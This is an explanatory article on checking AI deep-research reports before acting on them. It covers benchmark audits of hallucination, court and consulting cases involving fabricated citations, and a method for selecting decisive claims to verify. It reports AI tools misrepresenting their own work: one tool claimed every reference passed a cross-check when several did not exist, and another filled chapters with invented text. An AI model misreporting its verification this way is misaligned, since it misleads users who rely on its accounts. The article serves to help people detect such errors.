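# Checking AI research reports before acting on them: false claims, overconfidence and faulty advice

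## How deep-research tools work and where errors enter

A deep-research tool is an AI system that plans a search, reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations. The user types a request and may answer a follow-up question. *OpenAI's new 'deep research' agent is still just a fallible tool* (Raffaele Ciriello, University of Sydney, 2025) describes the version OpenAI released in February 2025, which browsed hundreds of sources and delivered a multi-page document within five to thirty minutes. People now use such reports to choose treatments, jobs, investments and legal arguments.

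Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and xAI (through its chatbot Grok) have introduced deep-research tools since late 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. In early 2026, Zhan, Fan and colleagues tested those four along with Alibaba's Qwen and an open-source tool from Salesforce in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. Companies replace the underlying model far more often than they rename the product, so a report's date matters as much as the product that produced it.

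A chatbot that answers from memory generates text from patterns in its training data without looking anything up, so any reference it gives is a reconstruction. A chatbot with a quick search sends one or two queries, reads the top results and writes a few paragraphs. A deep-research tool searches repeatedly, using what it finds in each round to decide what to look for in the next. It can find pages that a single search would miss, but a mistake made early on can affect every page of the finished report.

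### One question from plan to report

Zhan and colleagues model a run as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarising, in which the last summary is the final report. Suppose the owner of a 1930s house asks whether a heat pump would cost less to run than the present gas boiler, keeping the old radiators. Something can go wrong at each stage, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a real counterpart for each error. The team, at the phone maker OPPO, analysed about 1,000 reports.

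The tool first plans its research by splitting the request into smaller questions. If the plan omits the old radiators, every later search concerns houses with underfloor heating, and the report may be accurate but not apply to the user's house. In the OPPO collection, an open-source model called AFM was asked to rank the ten leading research groups in quantum networking. It returned a detailed method for producing such a ranking but did not list any groups.

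Next the tool sends queries to a search engine and chooses which results to open. For the heat pump it might open an installer's sales page and pass over a field trial. When OpenAI's o3 Deep Research wrote about Apple's Face ID, it repeatedly cited fmuser.org, a third-party news aggregator, although Apple's own security paper was the obvious source.

The tool then reads its sources, mostly to pull facts and figures out of long pages. A manufacturer's table might give the heat pump's efficiency on a mild day, and the tool might take that as the average for the winter. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research made a similar error when estimating the Chinese metro market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which a train draws current from the overhead line. It assumed six replacements a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. In the same run, it had found and cited a 2023 paper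 on strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, but it didn't use that paper in its market model. Errors like this are hard to spot because both the number and its source are real.

After each round, the tool condenses its findings into notes and uses them to plan the next round. No web page gives the annual heat demand of this house, so the tool writes down a guess of 12,000 kilowatt-hours. Three rounds later it multiplies that number by a fuel price, and nothing marks it as a guess any more. Perplexity Deep Research made the same kind of error on a larger scale when it was asked for a statistical review of twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors. It could not reach the necessary databases, but it kept its plan of eleven chapters and filled them with text it had made up.

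Last, the tool writes the report and attaches citations. It may cite a page about government grants for a sentence about savings in old houses, and attach the page that discusses those savings to a different sentence. In one of the OPPO cases, a report on AI-assisted psychotherapy listed 24 references. Several links were dead or pointed to entries that do not exist, and some of the real references were reviews or commentaries, which the user had excluded. The tool nevertheless wrote in the report that every reference had passed a cross-check.

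### Existence, support and truth

A claim is one statement in a report that can be found true or false, such as "this heat pump will use 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year". One sentence can contain several claims.

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact without support in its sources or in the world. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced the claim that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Private investors do not generally publish such figures, and the OPPO team judged the number a likely invention, though no one can confirm this without the fund's records. OpenAI warned at launch that its tool "can sometimes hallucinate facts", as quoted in the University of Sydney article.

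A fabricated source is a cited page, paper or case that never existed, such as the missing psychotherapy entries. An unsupported claim cites a real source that does not contain what the claim asserts, as with the savings sentence and the page about grants.

A report is overconfident when fewer of its claims prove right than its stated confidence implies, as when it marks ten claims as 90% certain and only six prove right. Readers can't tell from the tone which claims are guesses, because a model writes its guesses in the same fluent prose as its findings.

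These definitions separate three questions that readers easily confuse: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A working link shows only that the source exists. The installer's page may exist and promise that heat pumps halve fuel bills, but the page is an advertisement and the promise may be false. Zhan and colleagues use the word misattribution for a claim that its cited document does not support but another document from the same run does. Such a claim may be true. A fabricated source gives the reader no evidence for or against the claim.

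Most audits of these tools measure whether the cited passages support a report's claims. A program called an automated verifier can check this on a large scale, but it cannot easily tell whether the passages themselves are right.

### DeepHalluBench and the errors inside a run

Most tests grade only the finished report. Zhan and colleagues built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions, to audit the whole run. They collected the reasoning text and links each product displays, reconstructed the sequence of steps, and split it into individual claims and planned actions. Two annotators later read twenty runs in full, each containing about 155 actions and 286 claims. An automated verifier compared every claim in a final report with the documents cited for it, and every claim in the intermediate notes with all the documents the tool had retrieved.

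The revised version of the study sorts errors into four types. Grounding errors are claims that no retrieved document supports or that carry the wrong citation. Noise-induced errors occur when the tool finds the relevant evidence but omits it in favour of weaker material. Intent errors occur when the run departs from what the user asked, such as when a job search drops the condition "full-time". Propagation errors are later steps that would make sense if an earlier hallucination were true. The figure of 12,000 kilowatt-hours in the heat-pump example would lead to a series of these errors.

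The scores below come from the first version (February 2026), which counts propagated steps as faulty planning steps. Lower is better in the four error columns. The last two columns cover 25 questions that have an answer and 25 in which the researchers changed a detail so that no answer exists.

| Tool | Claims fabricated or misattributed | Neglect of evidence found (0 to 1) | Faulty planning steps | User's conditions ignored | Correct, answerable questions | Correct, unanswerable questions |
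|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 22% | 0.28 | 2% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 0.31 | 5% | 4% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0.39 | 3% | 19% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 23% | 0.24 | 2% | 11% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 27% | 0.48 | n/a | n/a | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 32% | 0.10 | 3% | 29% | 0% | 80% |

Grok has no planning score because its website does not show the intermediate steps. Zhan and colleagues do not state the model versions for the five commercial products, which limits what readers can infer from their results about the versions on sale today.

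The first column doesn't show the error rate of an ordinary report, because the researchers chose 75 of the questions on which Gemini's runs had scored worst and designed the other 25 to have no answer. This selection also puts Gemini at a disadvantage against its rivals. For the revised version, the researchers used two open-source tools instead of Gemini to choose the questions. Small gaps between products also mean little, because the verifier isn't accurate enough to separate a tool at 22% from one at 23%. On standard test sets, its accuracy was about 95% for claims about Wikipedia content and 87% for scientific claims.

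The tools differ more in the types of errors they make than in their error totals. Most errors from OpenAI's tool and Grok were fabrications, while most from Salesforce's tool were misattributions. A reader who finds a bad citation in a report from a tool like Salesforce's therefore has some chance of finding the evidence elsewhere in the reference list.

The two columns of correct answers need to be read together. Salesforce's tool had the highest overall score, 40% of the 50 questions, because it declined to answer most of them. Half the questions were impossible, so a program that always replied "no answer" would have scored 50%, more than any of the six tools. Gemini had the opposite fault and recognised none of the impossible questions. Only OpenAI's and Perplexity's tools got a fair number of both kinds right, and neither got more than a third of either kind.

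Zhan and colleagues traced later errors back to the ones that caused them. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of those originating errors occurred in the first third of the run. The Salesforce tool tended to fail later, with over 40% of its originating errors in the last third. The tools also made much less use of what they retrieved late in a run, although that material was more relevant, so early findings had an outsized influence on the result.

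The revised version tests whether a better model would fix these faults. The researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 inside the Salesforce tool, changed nothing else, and ran 20 questions. The late-stage share of propagation went from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the preference for early material barely changed. One tool and 20 questions are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that some of these faults come from how the tool organises its work, and that a new model alone will not remove them.

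### What FINDER adds

DeepHalluBench locates errors within a run, while FINDER, the OPPO team's benchmark, gives a better idea of what kinds of failure reach the reader. The team took 100 research tasks, had seven experts rewrite them in more detail, and added 419 checklist items for grading the reports. Five language models proposed failure categories, which human experts refined over several rounds into 14 types. The team tested systems current in late 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity Deep Research and Kimi K2. It also tested the open-source systems WebThinker, AFM, MiroThinker, Tongyi-DeepResearch, MiroFlow, OWL and OpenManus.

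Reasoning (understanding the task and planning) accounted for 28.14% of the failures, retrieval for 33.10% and generation (writing the report) for 38.76%. The most common type of failure was fabricated content (18.95%), followed by too little outside information (16.30%), shallow analysis (11.09%), departures from the required style or format (10.73%) and misunderstood requests (10.55%). Missing verification accounted for 8.72%. These percentages are all shares of failures, and the study does not report what share of sentences are fabricated.

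The pooled shares also hide large differences between products. The OPPO team reports each product's result as a score S, computed from the number of errors E over 100 tasks as S = 100 · cos(E/100 · π/2). Solving for E turns the scores back into counts:

| System | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Generation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |
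| o4-mini Deep Research | 23 | 46 | 70 |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 |

Kimi K2 had few problems with the task but many with the writing, which fits the invented investment return. o3 had the best citation accuracy in the study, with about 66% of its citations supported, but it also had the most retrieval errors of these five. A tool can cite its sources comparatively well and still have gathered the wrong ones, or too few.

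Gemini's lead deserves some caution, because Gemini models did much of the grading. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the citations and labelled failures, though on two open-source systems its labels agreed well with those of four human experts. The study's overall quality score divides a report's marks by the sum of those marks and the marks of a reference report, so 50 means "as good as the reference". Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote the reference, so its own score of 50.95 means that it did about as well as its own earlier work. Human writers can misread such figures too. The Decoder took the number from the study but wrote that Gemini "only scored 51 out of 100 points", as if it had lost half the marks.

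Both audits point to a failure to check the text against the evidence, as does research on more ambitious systems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) catalogues 45 patterns of failure in AI agents that attempt whole research projects. It attributes these failures to agents not routinely comparing what they produced with what they found and revising when the two disagree.

Where a run is most likely to fail depends on the question. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a test of finding very obscure facts, about 78% of failed runs had gone wrong in choosing a direction for the search. On GAIA, a test of more general assistant tasks, only about 6% had, and most failures came later, when the agent put its findings together. Someone who asked a tool to find the one court case or clinical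 trial that fits a description should therefore suspect the search first. Checking the report against its own sources will not reveal that the tool looked in the wrong place.

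## What has happened when people acted on unchecked AI research

Courts have the most complete records of what happens when people rely on AI research without checking it. Legal briefs list their sources in a standard form, opposing lawyers have good reason to look them up, and judges put the results in writing. Records from consulting, medicine and personal finance are less complete. Most of the people in these cases used ordinary chatbots or legal software, not deep-research tools, but they ran into the same two problems, fabricated sources and unsupported claims.

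### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who practised alone, asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit against his client, Affable Avenue. Two Flycatcher companies had sued Affable and other businesses for trademark infringement and selling stolen goods. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts what followed in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026).

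Two days after Feldman filed his brief, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. MacMull asked him to withdraw the brief by the next afternoon. Feldman replied that he had given up his subscription to a legal database and could not verify some citations, and he asked MacMull to check the corrected draft. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem, and MacMull reported the errors himself.

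Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His answer attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 ruling on fake citations. The words came from an article on a law firm's website and do not appear in the ruling. In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief. It cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, with the volume and page number of an unrelated criminal appeal. He had meant a real New York case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter.

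At the hearing, Judge Failla said that a quarter of the cases in the first brief were invented, and Feldman put the number at 14 out of 60. He testified that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research platform vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then AI again. He suggested that one of those rounds had introduced the errors. Failla did not find this account credible. She accepted only that AI had invented the cases, so the only support for the three rounds is Feldman's own testimony. He admitted that he had never checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered free access to Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases, but he said he had not had time to go.

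Looking up each citation there and opening the case would have exposed all 14 invented citations and the false quotations. Failla added that Feldman would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because he had submitted cases he had not read.

On 5 February 2026 she struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without any ruling on whether it had done anything wrong. She will assess damages once the claims against the other defendants are resolved. She called the penalty extraordinary and justified it mainly on the grounds that Feldman had kept filing false citations after several explicit warnings.

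In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs, according to the National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, and Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman could not afford more. Feldman argued that MacMull's investigation had been unnecessary, but Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations. Lawyers who suspect a fake citation now have some prospect of being paid for the time they spend proving it.

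### What the duty to verify requires

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the arguments in a filing have a basis in law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court said this means that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist and remain valid. A lawyer who cites cases without reading them therefore breaks the rule even if all the cases are real.

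Failla also had to find bad faith before she could impose her penalty. It was enough that Feldman knew his method would probably produce false citations and avoided finding out whether it had, even if he did not know the cases were fake.

Nicholas Blomfield's *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence* traces how English judges reached a similar position, starting with *Harber* (2023). In that case, a tribunal accepted that a woman appealing against a tax penalty had not known the authorities she cited were fabricated. It gave them no weight but showed her how to verify real ones. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court made no such allowance for lawyers and held them responsible for verifying whatever they submit, whichever tool they used. Some courts now include this duty in their procedural rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new rule requiring filers to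 verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

The reading requirement matters because a lawyer who confirms only that each case exists would miss nearly half of the errors in one analysis. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the analysis, in which LawDistrict examined 3,609 documented errors. About 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

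In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft, which the chatbot Claude had written. After this warning, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven more quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them. The lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. Searching each cited decision for the quoted words would have exposed the missing quotations, and reading the passages around the others would have revealed the misrepresentations.

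What people do after discovering an error also affects the outcome. Adam Feldman of Legalytics, who is not the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026), he reports that serious consequences were much rarer when lawyers admitted the problem promptly, and more common when they shifted blame or added new errors. Prompt admission did not spare lawyers who had done serious harm. Lawyers who confess early may also be more careful in other ways, so candour may not explain the whole difference. Feldman advises checking everything that came out of the same process after finding one false citation, and this advice applies outside the law too.

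### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company.

The rate of new cases seems to have levelled off, though it remains high. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, and Charlotin's page showed 1,398 in early May. The database therefore grew by a little over five cases a day over that period, and it grew at about the same rate from May to October. Andrea Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and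 third quarters of 2026.

Legal Reader, using the same database, says the problem is accelerating, with 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in all of 2025. The two accounts are compatible if the first quarter of 2026 was exceptionally bad. Neither shows whether lawyers have become more careful, because a ruling can come many months after the filing. Affable's brief, for example, dates from June 2025 and the judgment from February 2026. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about the offence because it no longer surprises them.

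Nobody knows how many filings contain AI research, so the 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database could represent a common failure or a rare one. He generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and he warns that the database does not cover all fake citations. It omits errors that neither the judge nor the opponent notices and errors that a lawyer corrects before filing.

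The number of British cases depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Matthew Lee, a barrister, lists 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), including suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. He places 64% of them in a category made up mostly of people representing themselves, and 18% in one for lawyers and their firms. He cautions that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes, because they don't account for how many people in each group use AI or how closely courts examine their papers.

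Estimating a tool's error rate requires asking it a known number of questions and checking every answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this for commercial legal research products, which search a database of real cases before answering. According to UNC Law Library, their study, published in 2025, found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. Companies have since updated their products, but lawyers who use specialised tools still cite fabricated cases. Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include one lawyer who cited seven after using LexisNexis and another who cited three from its Protégé assistant.

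### Consulting reports

Much like people who read deep-research reports, clients who buy a consultant's report get a long document full of references, based on research they didn't do. Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer systems that automatically penalise people on welfare. After the government published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book that he said was either "hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". The book was attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, but its subject was outside her field.

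Rudge found up to 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a federal judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. A library catalogue search for the book and a search of the judgment for the quoted words would have caught both errors. In its revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Skye Jacobs's *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* reports that the model had helped with a central part of the analysis, deciding whether the welfare system's code matched the official rules. The list of references shrank from 141 works to 127.

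Deloitte's staff had reviewed the AI's output. In a document that the Australian Department of Finance released, the firm explains that the review corrected some errors and missed others. Deloitte had told staff in training to compare all output with the source materials. A reviewer who checks only whether the text makes sense can easily miss an invented book title that sounds plausible.

The department kept the report's recommendations and said the substance had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and non-expert method. The removal of 14 references doesn't show which side is right. The department may be correct if other evidence supported the argument without the false references, but someone would have to recheck the analysis to know.

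Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about a fifth of the fee, according to CFO Dive. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* (2026) mistakenly gives the refund as A$440,000, the value of the whole contract. A reader could find this error by comparing two independent accounts.

A second case emerged in Canada in November 2025. Deloitte had written a health workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador for just under C$1.6 million, and Raconteur reports that it cited at least four sources that do not exist. An email to any of the researchers named in one of these citations would have shown that it was false. Fortune (2025) quotes one of them, the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy, who said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six alleged co-authors.

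The third concerns a proposed merger of universities in Western Australia, and its most serious errors were in sums that could have been checked with a calculator. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* relays the Guardian's findings. For one merger option, the report listed costs of A$514 million before the new university opened and A$145 million over the next five years, but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. For another option, it gave a total of A$823 million when the parts add up to A$512 million.

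Deloitte acknowledged using AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, but it is unclear whether AI produced the wrong totals. One link in the report still had a tag showing it came from ChatGPT. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state demanded its A$166,000 back and suspended the firm from most government work for three months. Officials again said the errors had not changed the main findings.

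In 2026 two other large firms withdrew reports they had published to promote themselves. The evidence comes mainly from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and so gains customers from such discoveries, but others can easily confirm its findings about citations. According to Raconteur, GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes led to nonexistent sources. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* (2026) adds that EY removed the report in May and stressed that it had not written the report for a client.

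EY cited a McKinsey study that does not exist. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) explains that GPTZero traced the reference to a finance blog that had mentioned the same nonexistent study months earlier. Anyone who searched for the study by name might have found the blog and taken it as confirmation. Only a search for the original on McKinsey's site would have revealed the problem.

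Most of the errors in KPMG's report on AI agents came from misusing real material. GPTZero judged that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source they named. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all independently confirmed problems, calling the claims about their use of AI untrue or misleading. The report also contradicted KPMG's own survey from the same month. It said that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while the survey put the figure at 71%, a discrepancy that checking the survey would have revealed.

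### Medicine and money

The consequences of bad medical advice are rarely recorded publicly, so the best evidence comes from experiments. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently they should seek care. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

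When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the people without a chatbot.

In their conversations with the AI, participants left out important symptoms and sometimes did not adopt a correct suggestion. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain and received opposite advice. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help. Users could check such advice by listing every symptom from the start, asking what would make the situation an emergency, and then giving the same facts to a nurse or a medical helpline.

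The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when given the scenarios directly, but that would not necessarily help the people using them. The 2024 models already identified the right condition nearly every time when given the full facts, so most of the drop in accuracy came from what people told them and what people did with the replies. Better questions from a model might prevent this drop, but a higher medical exam score is not evidence that people using the model will get more accurate results.

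AI tools can also miss a false assumption in a question about money. In 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Its scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. One question asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The legal limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without pointing this out, and anyone who followed it could have broken the tax rules. The limit is listed on the government's page on ISAs. These were quick answers from products that have since changed, so the scores are a poor guide to a long report written today.

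AI advice has also improved decisions, so people can also lose out by refusing to use it. Robert Korom and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. However, patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ clearly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, also took part in the study. The conditions were much more favourable than when a member of the public asks an AI about a headache, because a trained clinician had examined the patient and could reject a bad suggestion.

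People who cannot afford a professional may get no help at all without AI. Legal Reader reports that people representing themselves account for 60% of the US cases in LawDistrict's analysis, and many of them may have turned to a chatbot because they had no lawyer. Court records include only the filings that went wrong, so they don't show how many people missed fewer deadlines or made better arguments with a chatbot's help.

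### Who bears the loss

In professional work, skipping the check often harms the person who relied on the result more than the person who skipped it. Feldman owes MacMull nearly $39,000, but Affable lost its case, because a client is bound by what its lawyer does in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice. Affable could recover only what Feldman or an insurer can pay, and Failla had already reduced the fee award because of Feldman's limited means.

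The default judgment followed an unusually long series of offences, and some other clients have fared better. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. The Louisiana judge granted part of the motion that contained the false quotations.

Errors by judges and arbitrators affect people who may never have used AI. In Mississippi, a federal judge issued an order containing a nonexistent precedent and statements from fictitious witnesses after a law clerk used an AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court later threw out the injunction and sent the case to another judge. According to Charlotin's database, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on invented authorities. Both sides had paid for the arbitration.

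Public clients can demand money back, but Australian taxpayers still paid about A$343,000 for Deloitte's welfare report after the refund. Readers of the free EY and KPMG reports had no contract and nothing to reclaim. False claims can also reach people who never read the reports. Infobae describes a test in which GPTZero asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini about false information in a PwC report, and all three presented it as true. Even a careful person who later asks one of those tools may get the same false information, attributed to a well-known firm.

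People who use AI research for personal matters usually bear the loss themselves when it is wrong. Courts often let people who represent themselves off with a warning for a false citation, but the argument that relied on it is still unsupported. In April 2026, an Iowa appeals court considered the case of a woman who had represented herself and cited two fabricated cases. The court did not fine her, but it treated her points as abandoned because she had given no valid authority for them.

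## Deciding which claims to check, and how many

Checking every claim in a long report costs more than most readers will spend. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators verify 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, so a report with 60 claims would cost $450 to check to the same standard. A reader who can't afford that can still get most of the benefit in four steps:

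1. Write down the choice and what would change it.
2. Split the report into claims and number them.
3. Mark the decisive claims, meaning those that would change the choice if they were false.
4. Check all the decisive claims and a random sample of the rest.

### Starting from the choice

The owner of the 1930s house might write, "I will replace the boiler if a heat pump costs less to run with my present radiators." The decisive claims are then the house's annual heat demand, the heat pump's efficiency with those radiators, and the prices of gas and electricity. A paragraph on the growth of the heat-pump market is not decisive, however many figures it contains. Writing the choice down before reading also helps the owner notice if the report says nothing about old radiators, in which case checking its other claims will not be enough to decide whether to replace the boiler.

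To test whether a claim is decisive, the reader imagines that it is false and asks whether the choice would change. When two claims would change the choice only if both were false, both belong on the list.

Most of an answer is usually supporting material. Of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected, 25% answered the question directly, 65% added related information and 9% were irrelevant. About 22% of the direct claims that the annotators could settle were false, the same rate as for the supplementary claims. The answers came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 22% figure is out of date. An overall accuracy score can hide the errors that matter. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that the usual scores change little when key information is wrong.

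Experienced reviewers already choose in roughly this way. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers who review papers for leading computing conferences. These reviewers mostly checked the citations behind the most important claims, and one said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which three to five really mattered. They also skipped passages that seemed reasonable, which is riskier, because an invented source like the book in Deloitte's report can seem reasonable too. In a random sample, plausible claims are as likely to be checked as odd ones.

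### Splitting a sentence without losing its qualifiers

The usual way of splitting text into claims comes from *FActScore* (2023). Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and other freelancers looked up each fact in Wikipedia. The score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported.

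In the biographies ChatGPT wrote, sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Someone who confirms half of such a sentence may easily believe they have confirmed all of it. Accuracy was also lower towards the end of each biography and for more obscure people. The systems tested are long obsolete, but a reader checking a sample of claims today could still include some from the later pages and some about less familiar subjects.

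Splitting text into short statements can remove the conditions that made the original true. A 1980 letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Fang and colleagues say that other publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of those citations mentioned the hospital setting. Anyone who checked only whether the letter existed and reported rare addiction would have passed the citations that left the setting out.

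Lost context can also make a true sentence look false. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about John Smith's support for government regulation in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the sentence is reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find him opposing rules for AI or healthcare and reject the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson propose that missing context matters if adding it would change the verdict. When they tested claims that four programs had extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers, the verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the program and the search engine.

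Dates, places, groups of people, conditions and exclusions should stay attached to the claim they limit. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." It records the population as the core claim and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. A checker can then mark the year as wrong without rejecting the rest.

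The reader can put words taken from elsewhere in the report in square brackets, as Metropolitansky and Larson's program does, because an inferred word is less reliable than a stated one. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, recommend adding only as much context as the claim needs to stand alone.

Suppose the heat-pump report contains this sentence: "A 2024 field trial found that heat pumps cut heating bills in older houses by 20% where owners had fitted larger radiators." It splits into two claims:

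- Someone ran [or published] a field trial of heat pumps in older houses in 2024.
- In that trial, heating bills fell by 20% [on average] in older houses where owners had fitted larger radiators.

A careless split would produce the claim "heat pumps cut heating bills in older houses by 20%", and a quick look at the trial would seem to confirm it. But the result does not apply, because the owner wants to keep the old radiators. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which evidence supports part of a claim but not the whole. Its remedy is to check the evidence against the full claim again after finding support for the parts.

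Some sentences can be read in more than one way. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. Metropolitansky and Larson's program skips such sentences when the context doesn't make the meaning clear. A reader can also skip an ambiguous claim if it is minor, but if the decision depends on it, they need to open the source and check which meaning it supports.

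Splitting can also go too far. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be reduced to "California exists". Liu and colleagues tested two language models on short claims supplied with evidence, and both did best when they judged each claim whole. The larger model scored 86.2 on whole claims and 85.9 with the best splitting method, while the smaller scored 87.6 and 83.5. A short sentence can therefore be checked whole when the source is already open. Longer sentences still need splitting, especially when their parts rest on different sources.

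### When one claim is worth checking

A check is worth making when

(chance the claim is wrong) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss from acting on it) > cost of the check.

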